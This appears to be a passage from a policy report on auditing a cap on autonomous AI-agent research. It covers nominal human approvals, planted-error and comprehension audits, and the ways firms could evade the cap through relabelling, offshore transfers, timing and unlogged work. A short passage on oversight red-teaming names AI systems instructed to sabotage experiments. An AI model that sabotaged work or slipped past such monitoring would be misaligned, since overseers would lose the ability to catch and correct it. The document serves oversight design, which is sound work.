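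People could not approve every step agents take, even if a rule required it. Mint reports a billion agent decisions for Anthropic in August 2026. Approving them at one second each would take about 278,000 hours, or a month's full-time work for about 1,700 people. Software therefore does nearly all the checking, and its second stage sends only about 50 cases a week to a person.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that this second stage flagged one or two of every 1,000 transcripts. If these are the same transcripts as the roughly 100,000 flagged each week, the agents produced 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and this process sent about one in every one to two million to a person. Anthropic's employees also see agents' work when they read results and review code, so this rate leaves out much of the human attention that work receives.

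Approving fewer steps can even improve oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, more often let it proceed without approving each action, but also interrupted it more often. They seem to have replaced routine approvals with attention to the moments that mattered. A cap that rewarded approvals would push them back towards routine approval, which is less useful. Requiring one real decision on each finished task makes more sense than requiring hundreds of approvals along the way.

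### Tests of time and timing

The firm's software already records when a reviewer opened a result, which files they looked at, and when they signed, so an auditor can begin there. The auditor can divide the size of each task by the reviewing time to get a reading rate. If the example firm's records show 12,000 lines an hour for 150 tasks and 250 lines an hour for the rest, the auditor knows to examine the approvals for those 150.

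This test is easy to fool once reviewers know about it. If the rule sets a minimum of 30 minutes, they can open a result before lunch and sign it afterwards, or run a script that scrolls through the files. An auditor can catch the crudest cheating by looking for overlaps. A reviewer who had six results open between noon and one o'clock spent at most an hour on all six, so the firm should not claim six hours of review. The test also produces false alarms, because researchers discuss results in meetings and at whiteboards, where the software records nothing. And it requires close monitoring of employees, who may reasonably object.

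Bursts of signatures are another warning sign. If one manager approves 150 tasks between two and seven o'clock on the last Friday of the month, a likely explanation is that the manager didn't review them. However, some people read results during the week and sign them off in one sitting, so the auditor should check whether the manager had opened the files earlier. A firm that expects auditors to look for bursts can use a script to spread the signatures irregularly over the month. The simplest countermeasure is for the software to accept only one signature at a time, from a page that shows the result. This would remove the batch function that let Cigna's doctors clear 50 cases in ten seconds, though managers could still sign without reading the page.

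### Why a low refusal rate proves little

It is tempting to judge reviewers by how often they refuse or change a result. A reviewer who never refuses anything looks like a rubber stamp. But suppose agents make a serious mistake in 2% of tasks and a careful reviewer catches half of the mistakes. The reviewer then refuses 1% of tasks, and the chance of no refusals among 150 tasks is

0.99^150 ≈ 22%

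So a careful reviewer would have no refusals in more than one month in five, and more often with better agents. The refusal rate also falls if researchers correct agents during the work, which is better oversight than waiting until the end.

A higher refusal rate isn't conclusive either, because a firm can manufacture refusals. It could have agents include 15 obviously broken results among 165 submissions a month, and rejecting only those would give a refusal rate of about 9%. Reviewers could also send results back for small changes to wording or formatting. An auditor should read some of the refusals and check whether an automatic test had already found the fault and whether the firm lost anything by the refusal. Rejecting a result that a team spent three weeks on is better evidence of real review than rejecting a dozen files that would not run.

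A refusal rate is informative only if the auditor knows how many results deserved refusal. To estimate that, the auditor can have independent experts review a sample of approved tasks again, which takes as much expert time per task as the original review should have taken. The auditor can also plant known mistakes in results awaiting approval and count how many the reviewers catch.

### Planted errors

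In a planted-error test, the auditor inserts known faults into agents' results before a reviewer sees them and counts how many the reviewer catches. A fault might be a comparison in which one method received more training data than the other, or a test question that also appears in the training data. The test measures whether reviewers catch errors, which is the purpose of approval, without relying on how long they had a page open.

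Even careful reviewers miss some errors. If they normally find about half, as the developers in Kemerer and Paulk's study did with their own code, they have a one in 1,024 chance of missing ten in a row. So ten planted errors are enough to expose reviewers who read nothing, provided the errors are placed in the right tasks.

That condition matters at the example firm, where only 150 of the 750 reported assisted tasks, or 20%, have nominal approvals. If honest reviewers catch half of the planted errors and the others catch none, reviewers would catch 40% of errors scattered over all 750 tasks, instead of 50%. The auditor would need to plant about 200 errors to detect that difference reliably. Using reading rates and bursts to find the suspicious approvals, and then planting errors in later work that goes to the same reviewers, is much more efficient.

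The test has drawbacks. Reviewing ten results that the auditor has deliberately spoiled, at 90 minutes each, takes 15 hours of skilled time. The software must also withdraw each planted error as soon as the reviewer has signed, or the error could end up in an expensive training run. Staff may resent being deceived, although the firm can tell them in general terms that such tests take place.

A firm can game the test by warning reviewers when a batch of errors is due, or by learning what the auditor's errors look like. It can also run an AI tool that searches every result for planted errors and alerts the reviewer, who would then score well without having understood anything. Such a tool may be worth having, but its catches don't measure how well the reviewer checks the work. The auditor can respond by writing new errors each time, choosing mistakes of reasoning that are hard to detect automatically,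 and asking the reviewer afterwards to explain what was wrong.

Chan and colleagues propose a related test called oversight red-teaming, in which a company checks whether its oversight would catch an AI system instructed to sabotage experiments. Bodkin and colleagues, who describe the proposal, note that it concentrates on automated oversight. A cap would need a version that tests human reviewers.

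### Asking reviewers to explain the work

The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose resemble an oral examination. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, study it, and call the people responsible at short notice to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, where they must explain how the work was designed, what it does and why they made the main decisions. They may use AI tools to find and display files, but not to answer questions. They do not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often nobody in the industry can. If they fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they have filled the gap in their understanding.

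Random selection makes the number of audits manageable. If a fraction p of the work would fail, the chance that n audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but with a rate of 5%, it takes 90. At the example firm, where 20% of approvals are nominal, 21 audits would be enough. But one failure would not show that the firm had broken the cap. An auditor would need nearly 200 audits, or about 300 hours of meetings plus preparation, to estimate the 20% to within about five percentage points. Comprehension audits are therefore better for detecting a problem than for correcting the reported share.

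Reviewers could cram before the meeting, which is why the proposal calls for short notice and lets auditors depart from their prepared questions. The proposal also requires only that someone on the team understand each important aspect of the work. That is sensible for large projects, but a cap depends on whether the person who approved a task could judge it. A firm could send one knowledgeable engineer to every meeting while others sign without reading. For a cap, the auditor should question the person who signed. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tried comprehension audits, so their costs and error rates are unknown.

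The audits could also improve reviews directly. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Mosier and colleagues (1996), in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. But if the firm punishes individual reviewers for failures, they will learn to hide what they do not understand, so the proposal directs the consequences at the organisation and prohibits retaliation.

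### Could the reviewer have refused?

A reviewer who reads slowly, catches every planted error and can explain the work may still have no power to stop it. To test whether reviewers have that power, an auditor should trace what happened after they refused tasks. If a task came back a day later and a different reviewer approved it unchanged, the firm may have looked for someone willing to sign. The second reviewer may also have been right, so the auditor should look for a pattern, such as one manager who always receives the tasks that others refuse. The auditor can also ask reviewers in confidential interviews whether refusals affect promotions, and check pay records to see whether reviewers earn more for clearing more tasks.

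A firm can stage this evidence too, by accepting refusals on minor experiments and overruling them on the few that matter for its next model. The auditor should therefore start with the largest tasks. If reviewers have never refused a large task, the auditor has no refusal to trace, but can create a test case by planting an error. Suppose a reviewer finds a serious planted error in work that a training run is waiting on, reports it to her manager, and signs anyway an hour later. Her approval was nominal even though she had the time, information and competence to review the work.

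## Checking the boundary: affiliates, contractors and unmeasured periods

An auditor can test an approval only if the task appears in the firm's records. A developer can keep autonomous tasks out of those records by having another company do them, or by doing them at times that nobody measures. If the example firm moves 200 of its 400 autonomous tasks to a separate company, it reports

(400 − 200) / (1,000 − 200) = 200 / 800 = 25%

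Agents still carry out all 400 tasks, and the firm still uses the results. Its report is identical to one from a firm that actually dropped 200 tasks, although that firm ends the month with only 800 results.

To meet the cap, a firm with true share s and cap c must move a fraction (s − c) / (s(1 − c)) of its autonomous tasks. This fraction is half for the example firm, 96% for a firm at 90%, and about 10% for a firm at 27%. Relabelling involves fewer tasks than transferring them (150 instead of 200), but it requires a false or strained statement about each task, which a transfer does not.

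The company that receives the tasks has a share of 200/200, or 100%. Moving tasks between companies cannot change their combined share of 40%, so at least one of them always has a share of at least 40%. A transfer therefore gets around the cap only if the receiving company is exempt, for instance because it is small, foreign or not a frontier developer. If the cap exempted companies that do fewer than 60 research tasks a month, the firm could give 50 tasks to each of four start-ups.

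Applying the cap to a whole corporate group would stop the firm from gaming it through transfers within the group, but the firm could still lower its share by buying other companies. Suppose it buys a laboratory whose staff do 600 assisted tasks a month on speech recognition for hearing aids. The group's share then falls from 400/1,000, or 40%, to 400/1,600, or 25%. A minimum task size would not exclude these tasks, because they are real research. The group total should include only work that contributes to the firm's frontier models, so someone would have to trace which work does.

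### How the results come back

The firm gains from a transfer only if it gets the results, and their return usually leaves a record.

| Route | What returns to the firm | Records an auditor could request |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary or joint venture | Code, trained models, experimental results | Licences between the companies, shared staff, group accounts, shared computing accounts |
| Offshore contractor running the firm's own models | Results and code made to order | Service contract, invoices, logs of access to the models |
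| Start-up whose results the firm buys | A finished method, and often the people behind it | Investment and option agreements, purchase price, earlier model access |
| Supplier of finished products | Code, datasets or trained models | Invoice and licence, but usually nothing about how the supplier made the product |

A subsidiary leaves the most records, but its payments may reveal little, because the parent can fund it with one transfer a year and license the results back for a token fee. Shared computing accounts and code that moves between the two companies are better evidence.

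When an offshore contractor uses the firm's own models, the firm's servers record each request. However, frontier developers sell model access to many customers, so the contractor's requests may look like anyone else's. An auditor should look for customers that have access to unreleased models or private code, and for customers that the firm also pays. A contractor that pays the firm $1 million for model access and bills it $1.2 million for research is probably doing the firm's own work, though an ordinary supplier that uses the firm's models would show a similar pattern.

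When a firm buys a start-up's results, the regulator has to decide which months the start-up's tasks count in. Suppose the start-up does 200 autonomous tasks a month for six months before the sale. If the regulator counts all 1,200 in the month of purchase, the firm's share for that month is 1,400/2,000, or 70%. If it counts them in the months when the start-up did them, the firm's share is 40% in each of the six. The second method describes the work better, but it would put a firm over the cap for January even if the firm first heard of the start-up in June. That method is fair only if, before the work began, the firm had funded the start-up, supplied it with models or held an option to buy.

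Finished products are the hardest to trace. Every developer uses code that outsiders wrote, and a dataset that agents produced may be on sale to ten developers at once. A supplier with a single customer deserves more attention than one with a public price list. The auditor can also trace where each of the main changes in the recipe for the firm's latest model came from. This covers all four routes, but it requires access to the firm's most valuable secrets.

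### Ownership: the 50% line

The simplest legal boundary is a percentage of ownership. US export controls recently adopted one because a narrower boundary had failed. The Entity List names foreign organisations that can receive certain American goods only under a licence. Until 2025, the restrictions covered a listed company and its branches, but not a "legally distinct" subsidiary unless officials listed that too. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in the Federal Register (2025) that listed companies could evade the restrictions by creating new foreign companies, which officials then had to add to the list through further rules. A regulator would have the same problem if a cap applied only to a named developer.

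BIS's replacement, the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, automatically extends the restrictions to any foreign company that is at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that the rule adds their stakes together, so two listed companies with 30% and 20% meet the threshold. If a cap on autonomous AI research lacked that provision, two developers could avoid it by setting up a joint research company in which each held less than half.

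The obvious way around the rule is to own only 49% of the company doing the work. BIS treats a large minority stake or shared board members as a warning sign that exporters must look into, and it asked the public whether the threshold should be lower. But with a 10% threshold, a developer would be responsible for the research of every start-up in which it had made a modest investment, including those whose task records it had no right to see. The rule also extends only from owners to the companies they own. If a developer's parent set up a sister company to do the autonomous work, a similar rule would not cover that company unless the rule also named the parent.

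The Affiliates Rule was in force for only six weeks, too short a time to judge how well it works. BIS suspended it for one year from 10 November 2025, according to a second notice in the Federal Register (2025). National Law Review reports that on 9 November 2026 BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, after which the rule returns unless BIS acts again. Until then the old "legally distinct" standard applies, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*.

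Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension, but that the extension matches a trade truce in which China suspended its restrictions on rare earth exports. The Entity List stayed in force. A government could similarly keep a 25% cap on autonomous research but give up the clause on affiliates in a negotiation, and few people outside the industry would notice that the cap had become much easier to avoid.

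### Control

A test based on control depends on who makes the decisions. The best-developed version is in IFRS 10, the international accounting standard on group accounts. Under IFRS 10, a company controls another if and only if it has power over the other's main activities, is exposed to returns that vary with the other's performance, and can use its power to affect those returns. In one example from the standard's guidance, an investor holds 48% of the votes in a company, and thousands of other shareholders hold no more than 1% each. The investor has control, although it would fall below a 50% ownership line.

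A regulator could save effort by starting from the group accounts, since accountants have already judged which companies the developer controls. But the accounting standard is designed to show investors what a group owns and owes, and research can easily take place outside the group as the standard defines it. If two developers each own half of a joint venture and must agree on every important decision, neither controls it alone, so neither consolidates it. Under the guidance, economic dependence alone does not amount to power either, so a contractor could earn all its income from one developer and still be independent for accounting purposes.

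California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety and transparency of frontier AI developers, also defines affiliates by control. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. This covers sister companies, which an ownership rule can miss, but the law does not define control.

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, so a developer cannot escape those duties by booking its sales through an affiliate. But the affiliate clause does not add an affiliate's research to the developer's. A subsidiary that ran only small experiments, even thousands of them, would not itself be a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26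 computing operations. A cap that copied the clause would specify which firms it covers, but it would need a second clause to specify whose tasks they must count.

### Benefit, and the Frascati distinction

The third test depends on who gets the research, regardless of corporate structure. The US government moved in this direction after Chinese companies found a way to use chips they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how they appeared able to rent time on the most advanced AI chips in other countries' data centres, while Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of chip importers. The chips never had to enter China because the results could be sent over the internet, as the results of autonomous research can be.

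BIS answered in November 2026 with a rule on remote access. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides computing power above a set limit "to or for" a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or certain other countries. The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count together, so a customer cannot stay under the limit by renting a little from each. Access through an intermediary also counts, and a data centre that changes how it uses the chips after delivery may need a new authorisation. Exporters must also obtain evidence of whether a data centre's customers are Chinese-owned or Chinese-controlled. BIS says this requirement is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate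 restructurings or spinoffs".

A cap could similarly count all autonomous research that another company does "to or for" the developer, but those words would need a definition. BIS maintains that its 2023 rule, which restricted chips sent abroad "for an entity" with headquarters in China, already covered rented computing power. That coverage was not explicit in the text, and for three years companies could plausibly read the rule as excluding rented computing power.

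Taken literally, a benefit test covers too much. If agents at a university discover a better training method and the university publishes it, every developer would benefit and have to count work it had no part in. Limiting the test to research that the developer paid for or requested would solve this, but a developer could then offer a public prize to anyone who makes training 5% cheaper. The developer would not have requested work from any particular company, and the winner might have used agents for all of it.

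The Frascati Manual, the OECD's guide to measuring research and development, separates research that an organisation performs from research that it pays others to perform. It calls the first intramural, whoever funds it, and the second extramural. National totals include only intramural research, so that a project funded by one company and performed by another is counted once.

If the cap used only the intramural figure, the example firm could truthfully report 25%. The 200 transferred tasks would count as the contractor's intramural research, and if the contractor were abroad, they might not appear in any report. The firm should therefore report both figures, 200 of 800 tasks inside the firm and 200 more outside, so that the regulator can calculate the combined share of 40%. If two developers pay for the same task, both can count it, because their shares are not added together as they would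 be in a national total.

The manual's measure is spending, which would be a poor basis for a cap. If an autonomous task costs a tenth as much as an assisted one, the example firm's 400 autonomous tasks account for only about 6% of its research spending. The manual's definition of extramural research also excludes payments for finished products, because the buyer is not paying for research to be performed.

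The manual's treatment of outside staff is more useful. It counts people employed elsewhere towards an organisation's intramural research if they take part in the organisation's own projects. A cap could treat work as internal whenever it uses the developer's unreleased models, private code or computing accounts, whoever employs the people involved. This would cover most contractors and subsidiaries without the need to examine shareholdings. It would also wrongly include some customers who test an unreleased model for their own purposes. The rule would need an exception for them, which a contractor could try to use.

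The table applies the three tests to the same arrangements.

| Who does the autonomous work | Ownership of at least 50% | Control | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned subsidiary | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Equal joint venture that needs both partners' agreement | Counts | Does not count | Counts |
| Company in which the developer has 48% and nobody else has more than 1% | Does not count | Counts | Counts if the developer uses the results |
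| Independent contractor | Does not count | Usually does not count | Counts |
| Seller of a dataset that anyone can buy | Does not count | Does not count | Counts only on a literal reading |

A drafter could count a task if it meets any of the three criteria, which would leave mainly prizes and finished products uncounted. The drawback is that honest firms with many partners would have to collect task records from companies they do not run.

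### Research outside the country

A country can require a developer within its borders to report all its research worldwide, but checking the report is harder. Inspectors need another country's consent to enter a contractor's office there, and that country's government may forbid the contractor to hand over its records. Autonomous research is also unusually easy to move abroad, because a developer can assign the same agents to a different company's account, whereas a car maker moving production would have to build a factory.

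Export controls partly overcome this problem by attaching conditions to goods that a foreign company wants. Under the remote-access rule, if a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use. A cap could similarly treat outside research as autonomous unless the supplier shows how it was done.

That would pressure evasive contractors, but it would also affect honest firms whose suppliers have legitimate secrets. Suppose a firm does 240 of its 1,000 tasks autonomously and buys the results of another 50 from a supplier that will not explain its methods. The firm's share rises from 24% to 290/1,050, or 27.6%, which puts it over the cap even if people did all the supplier's work.

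A rule based on where machines are located has the opposite gap. According to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, the remote-access rule as written does not cover computing power rented from a data centre inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips. A national cap limited to research on domestic computers would miss work that a domestic developer ran in its foreign data centres. Covering only domestic companies instead would leave out a foreign laboratory that rented computers in the country.

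No affiliate clause applies to foreign developers with no connection to the country. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that a halt to dangerous AI development must extend to all countries, since otherwise the next developer would continue. They guess that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction. Their proposal goes much further than a cap, but the argument also applies to milder rules. A cap in one country could systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries, which IFP recommends that near-term policies avoid.

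The two problems need different remedies. The cap does not apply to a foreign rival that has AI do 90% of its research autonomously, so the rival is not gaming it, and only an international agreement could bring the rival under a cap. A domestic firm that sends half of its autonomous work abroad is gaming the cap, but its home country can act against it as long as the firm wants to keep its offices, staff or customers there.

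### Choosing when to do the work

A firm can also keep all its research in-house and choose when to do it. Suppose the regulator measures only one week in each month, and the example firm knows which. In an ordinary week it completes 100 autonomous and 150 assisted tasks. If it holds back 50 autonomous tasks during the measured week, it reports

50 / (50 + 150) = 25%

and spreads the delayed tasks over the other three weeks, when the share is 350/800, or about 44%. The month still ends with 400 autonomous tasks out of 1,000. The firm had to delay only an eighth of its autonomous work, and only by a few days. English emergency departments that brought in extra staff while the government was measuring had to pay for them, but a developer can reschedule agents almost for free.

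An annual average removes the unmeasured weeks but allows large swings. Under a 25% annual cap, a firm that does 1,000 research tasks a month could do 3,000 a year autonomously. It could do all of its research autonomously for one quarter and none of it autonomously for the other nine months. Its annual report would be accurate, but people could have taken no part in its research for the whole period in which it developed a new model. A firm whose autonomous share rises evenly from 0% in January to 50% in December would also comply, since its average is 25%.

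Shorter periods limit these swings but penalise firms more often for chance variation. Suppose each of a firm's tasks independently has a 23% chance of being autonomous. With 1,000 tasks a month, the firm would exceed 25% in about one month in 15, and with 250 tasks a week, in more than one week in five. A drafter could combine a monthly limit of 25% with a looser weekly limit, such as 35%, which this firm would almost never exceed by chance. Measuring the example firm's 44% weeks would show that they broke the weekly limit.

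### Air pollution on unmonitored days

The best evidence that people respond to a known measurement schedule comes from air pollution monitoring in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on fine particles in the air, and a county that exceeds them faces costly restrictions. Because daily monitoring is expensive, many sites take measurements only one day in six, on dates the EPA publishes in advance.

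Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used daily satellite measurements to see what happened on the other five days, when the ground monitors were off. Across 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013, pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. It was flat across the unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the monitored day. Weather and traffic can't easily explain this pattern, because neither follows a six-day cycle.

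Zou also checked places where nobody had a reason to game the schedule. He found no gap at sites with daily monitoring, or around monitors that followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When the government retired a one-day-in-six monitor, pollution rose on the dates it would have run, and the gap at that site closed. Polluters had apparently been cutting back on monitored days rather than moving pollution to other days. The gap was close to zero when a county's recent air had been good, but exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit. An auditor of a cap should likewise pay most attention to timing at firms close to 25%.

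The satellite data cannot show who cut back on pollution. Local governments may have helped by issuing public warnings that asked people to pollute less. They were 10% more likely to issue a warning if it would start on a monitored day, but that increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data.

The average effect of 1.6% is small, but it probably understates what a developer could do. A county's pollution comes from thousands of vehicles, homes and factories that no one can turn down all at once for a day, whereas one manager can pause all of a developer's agents.

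EPA OIG's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), by the agency's inspector general, supports the general concern but differs from Zou on the details. Using data from 2014 to 2020, it found that pollution was about 9% higher when monitors on a one-day-in-three schedule were off. Zou had found a gap of less than 0.3% at such sites, too small to distinguish from chance. The report's analysis of the one-day-in-six sites was inconclusive. The two studies covered different years and measured pollution in different ways, so it is unclear whether measuring twice as often would greatly reduce gaming.

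EPA OIG also found about 4% more pollution on days when daily monitors were off than on days when they were working. This need not contradict Zou, who compared calendar dates at daily sites. The OIG result suggests a different problem, in which measurement stops on high-pollution days. OIG found no proof of malicious behaviour at any specific site.

A small gap can matter near a legal limit. Of the sites where air was worse when the monitor was off, 18% met the standard but would have missed it if the gap had been taken into account. EPA OIG recommended that the agency restrict access to the monitoring schedule and regularly compare the monitors with independent measurements, and the agency agreed. Computing records could serve as the independent measurements for a cap.

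### Work that never enters the log

A developer can also do autonomous work that it never records as a task. If the example firm leaves 200 of its 400 autonomous tasks out of the log, it again reports 200/800, or 25%. An auditor cannot tell from this report whether the firm dropped the work, transferred it or failed to record it.

Some omissions would be innocent. A researcher might start an agent from a personal account because it is quicker, or the logging software might fail during a busy week. Others would follow from the definition of a task. An autonomous task ends with an accepted result, so an experiment whose result nobody accepts does not count. Suppose an agent tests 50 ways to filter training data, and a researcher reads its notes on all 50 but formally accepts none. She then writes a short plan based on the best one and supervises an agent while it repeats the work. The log shows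 one assisted task and none of the 50 experiments behind it. A rule could require firms to log every agent run, accepted or not, but then the 49 useless runs would each count as much as the good one.

Gaps in a developer's log can be evidence of deliberate evasion. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) presents a method for detecting whether local governments skip pollution monitoring when they expect the air to get worse. A similar EPA analysis, described by the agency's inspector general, found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle monitoring sites were missing data more often on high-pollution days than on other days. An auditor could check whether a developer's logging fails more often when its AI agents are busiest. Heavy use can also crash logging software by accident, so the auditor should also ask how quickly the developer repaired the software and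 whether it recovered the missing records.

### Random and unannounced measurement

A firm cannot schedule its work around measurements if it does not know when they will happen. The EPA avoided random dates mainly because a technician must visit each monitor to collect a filter, and irregular visits cost more. A regulator that uses a developer's electronic log does not have this problem. It can wait until the month ends, when the firm can no longer postpone any work, then choose days at random and examine what the firm recorded on them. The firm could still alter the log, so it should send the regulator a digital fingerprint of the log each night, which would reveal any later change without disclosing the contents.

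Random days can miss short bursts. Agents can work in parallel, so the example firm might complete 200 autonomous tasks in two days. If the regulator picks three days out of 30, the chance that it misses both is

(28 × 27 × 26) / (30 × 29 × 28) ≈ 81%

Picking individual tasks at random from the whole month works better, since half of the firm's autonomous tasks would come from those two days. A sample of 100 tasks would typically estimate the share to within about five points, enough to tell 40% from 25%. For a firm at 27%, the regulator would need to examine about 660 of the 1,000 tasks to bring the typical error down to one point, so it might as well check them all.

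Inspectors can visit the firm's offices unannounced to look for work that is missing from the log. They can compare the agents they see running with the entries that appear that evening. But the firm can stop its agents while the inspectors are signing in, and a visit to its headquarters would not reveal work at a contractor abroad. The firm can also learn to predict regular visits if inspectors need security clearance or book the same hotel each time.

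To detect hidden research projects, Scher and colleagues rely on interviews, whistleblowers and inspections that one country can demand of another. Whistleblowers would be especially useful for detecting transfers and unlogged work, because an employee may know where an idea came from when no record shows it. But automation weakens this safeguard by reducing the number of people who know about a secret project. If agents do the work of fifty researchers, perhaps only two or three employees will know enough to report it.

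## Testing a reported share against independent evidence

A developer that wants to avoid attention could combine several methods and use each one sparingly. Suppose the example firm relabels 60 of its 400 autonomous tasks as assisted, moves another 60 to an outside company, and splits 180 of its 600 genuine assisted tasks in two. It then reports 400 − 60 − 60 = 280 autonomous tasks and 600 + 180 + 60 = 840 assisted ones:

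280 / (280 + 840) = 280 / 1,120 = 25%

Agents still carry out all 400 autonomous tasks, and the total number of tasks rises by only 12%. Each change is small enough to have an innocent explanation, but a different check catches each one.

| What the firm did | Check that finds it | Share after correcting only this |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelled 60 autonomous tasks | Outside experts rate a sample of the assisted tasks | 340 / 1,120 = 30.4% |
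| Split 180 assisted tasks in two | Compare task sizes before and after the cap | 280 / 940 = 29.8% |
| Moved 60 autonomous tasks out | Trace results in the firm's code back to task records | 340 / 1,180 = 28.8% |
| All three | All three checks | 400 / 1,000 = 40% |

Any one of these corrections may be enough to show that the firm broke the cap, but an auditor who wants to know how much research the agents do alone needs all three, because each check misses things the others catch. Experts who rate a sample will correctly judge both halves of a split task to be assisted, and they won't see tasks that have left the firm. A comparison of task sizes misses relabelled tasks, because relabelling doesn't change a task's size.

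### Rating a sample of tasks

Of the 840 tasks that the firm reports as assisted, 60 (7.1%) are really autonomous. If an auditor picks 50 of the 840 at random and judges each one correctly, the chance of finding at least one false label is about

1 − (780 / 840)^50 ≈ 97.5%

With a sample of 20, the chance is 77%.

One false label is weak evidence of gaming, since honest firms make mistakes too. The auditor has to estimate the number of false labels, and a sample of 50 tasks is too small for that. It would contain 3.6 false labels on average, but could easily contain anywhere from two to five. If the auditor found two and scaled up to 840 tasks, the estimate would be 34 false labels and a corrected share of 28%. Finding five would raise the estimate to 84 false labels and a share of 32.5%.

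Raters' mistakes can also outnumber the false labels when false labels are rare. Suppose a rater judges 90% of tasks correctly, whether the tasks are autonomous or assisted. If she rates all 840, she flags 54 of the 60 false labels, but also 78 of the 780 correct ones. She therefore flags 132 tasks, or 15.7% of the total, and 59% of those flags are wrong. An auditor who counted every flagged task as autonomous would put the firm's share at 36.8% instead of 30.4%. If all 840 labels were correct, the same rater would still flag 84 of them.

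If the auditor knows how accurate the rater is, a simple correction recovers the true figure. Let p be the fraction of labels that are false, a the rater's accuracy, and f the fraction she flags. She flags false labels when she is right and correct labels when she is wrong, so

f = ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)

and therefore

p = (f − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1) = (0.157 − 0.1) / 0.8 ≈ 7.1%

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It estimates how many labels are false but not which ones, so a regulator could not use it to penalise the firm for any particular task. A second rater could help identify the false labels by reviewing the 132 flagged tasks. If she is as accurate as the first rater and her mistakes are independent of the first rater's, she would again flag about 49 of the 54 false labels and only 8 of the 78 correct ones. In practice, both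 raters are likely to misjudge the same ambiguous tasks, so she would wrongly flag more of the correct labels.

Because the rater makes errors, the auditor also needs a larger sample, about 200 rated tasks, to distinguish this firm reliably from one with no false labels. The correction is sensitive to the rater's assumed accuracy. If the rater correctly identifies only 88% of the genuine assisted tasks but the auditor assumes 90%, the formula gives 9.5% instead of 7.1%. The auditor can measure accuracy by including some tasks whose status is known, perhaps because an outside observer watched them from start to finish. But such tasks are probably clearer than ordinary ones, so the rater will look more accurate than she is.

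### Comparing the report with other records

Reconciliation means comparing a reported figure with separate records that should agree with it. A developer keeps many such records, including computing bills, staff hours and the history of its code, for its own reasons. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and how well people oversee it. The metrics are meant to inform companies and governments about automation in general, but several could also test a reported share.

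| Metric | What it could reveal under a cap | How an honest firm could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| How computing power is divided among activities | Agents use more than the reported autonomous tasks would need | The firm has switched to a more expensive model |
| How researchers spend their time | Staff hours are too few for the reported assisted tasks | Better tools have made each task quicker |
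| Lists of what agents may do without approval | Agents need no approval for work that the firm reports as assisted | Staff take part anyway |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Staff adopt agents' recommendations on training runs unchanged | The recommendations are good |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | Reviewed work has as many late defects as unreviewed work | Reviewers receive the harder tasks |

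Chan and colleagues warn that no single metric tracks automation perfectly and recommend using them in combination. The example firm illustrates why. Suppose that before the cap, an autonomous task typically used $1,000 of agent computing and an assisted task $250. From the firm's report, the auditor would expect a monthly bill of

280 × $1,000 + 840 × $250 = $490,000

The agents actually did 340 autonomous tasks inside the firm and helped with 600 assisted ones, which cost

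340 × $1,000 + 600 × $250 = $490,000

The actual bill equals the one the auditor expects, even though the report is false. The 60 relabelled tasks cost $45,000 more than the auditor expects, while the 180 extra records raise the auditor's estimate by $45,000. At other prices the two errors would cancel only partly, but a firm that knew the auditor's formula could choose its numbers so that they cancel fully. If the auditor first finds the split tasks and counts each one once, the expected bill falls to $445,000, and the actual bill is 10% higher than that.

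Splitting tasks and relabelling them both add to the shortfall in staff hours. If a genuine assisted task takes four hours of staff time, the 840 reported tasks should take 3,360 hours. The firm's staff spend only 2,400 hours on the 600 genuine ones, a shortfall of 29%. Counting each split task once reduces the shortfall to 9%, which is due to the 60 relabelled tasks.

Researchers' hours are harder to measure than computing. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to categorise what is on a researcher's screen, but rate this as only moderately feasible, partly because of privacy concerns. The software would also miss work done away from the screen, such as solving a problem on a walk. Headcount is easier to obtain but less informative. Chan and colleagues expect that human labour could become more valuable before full automation, because people would still have to do whatever AI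 could not, so a firm might hire more researchers while its agents took over more of the work.

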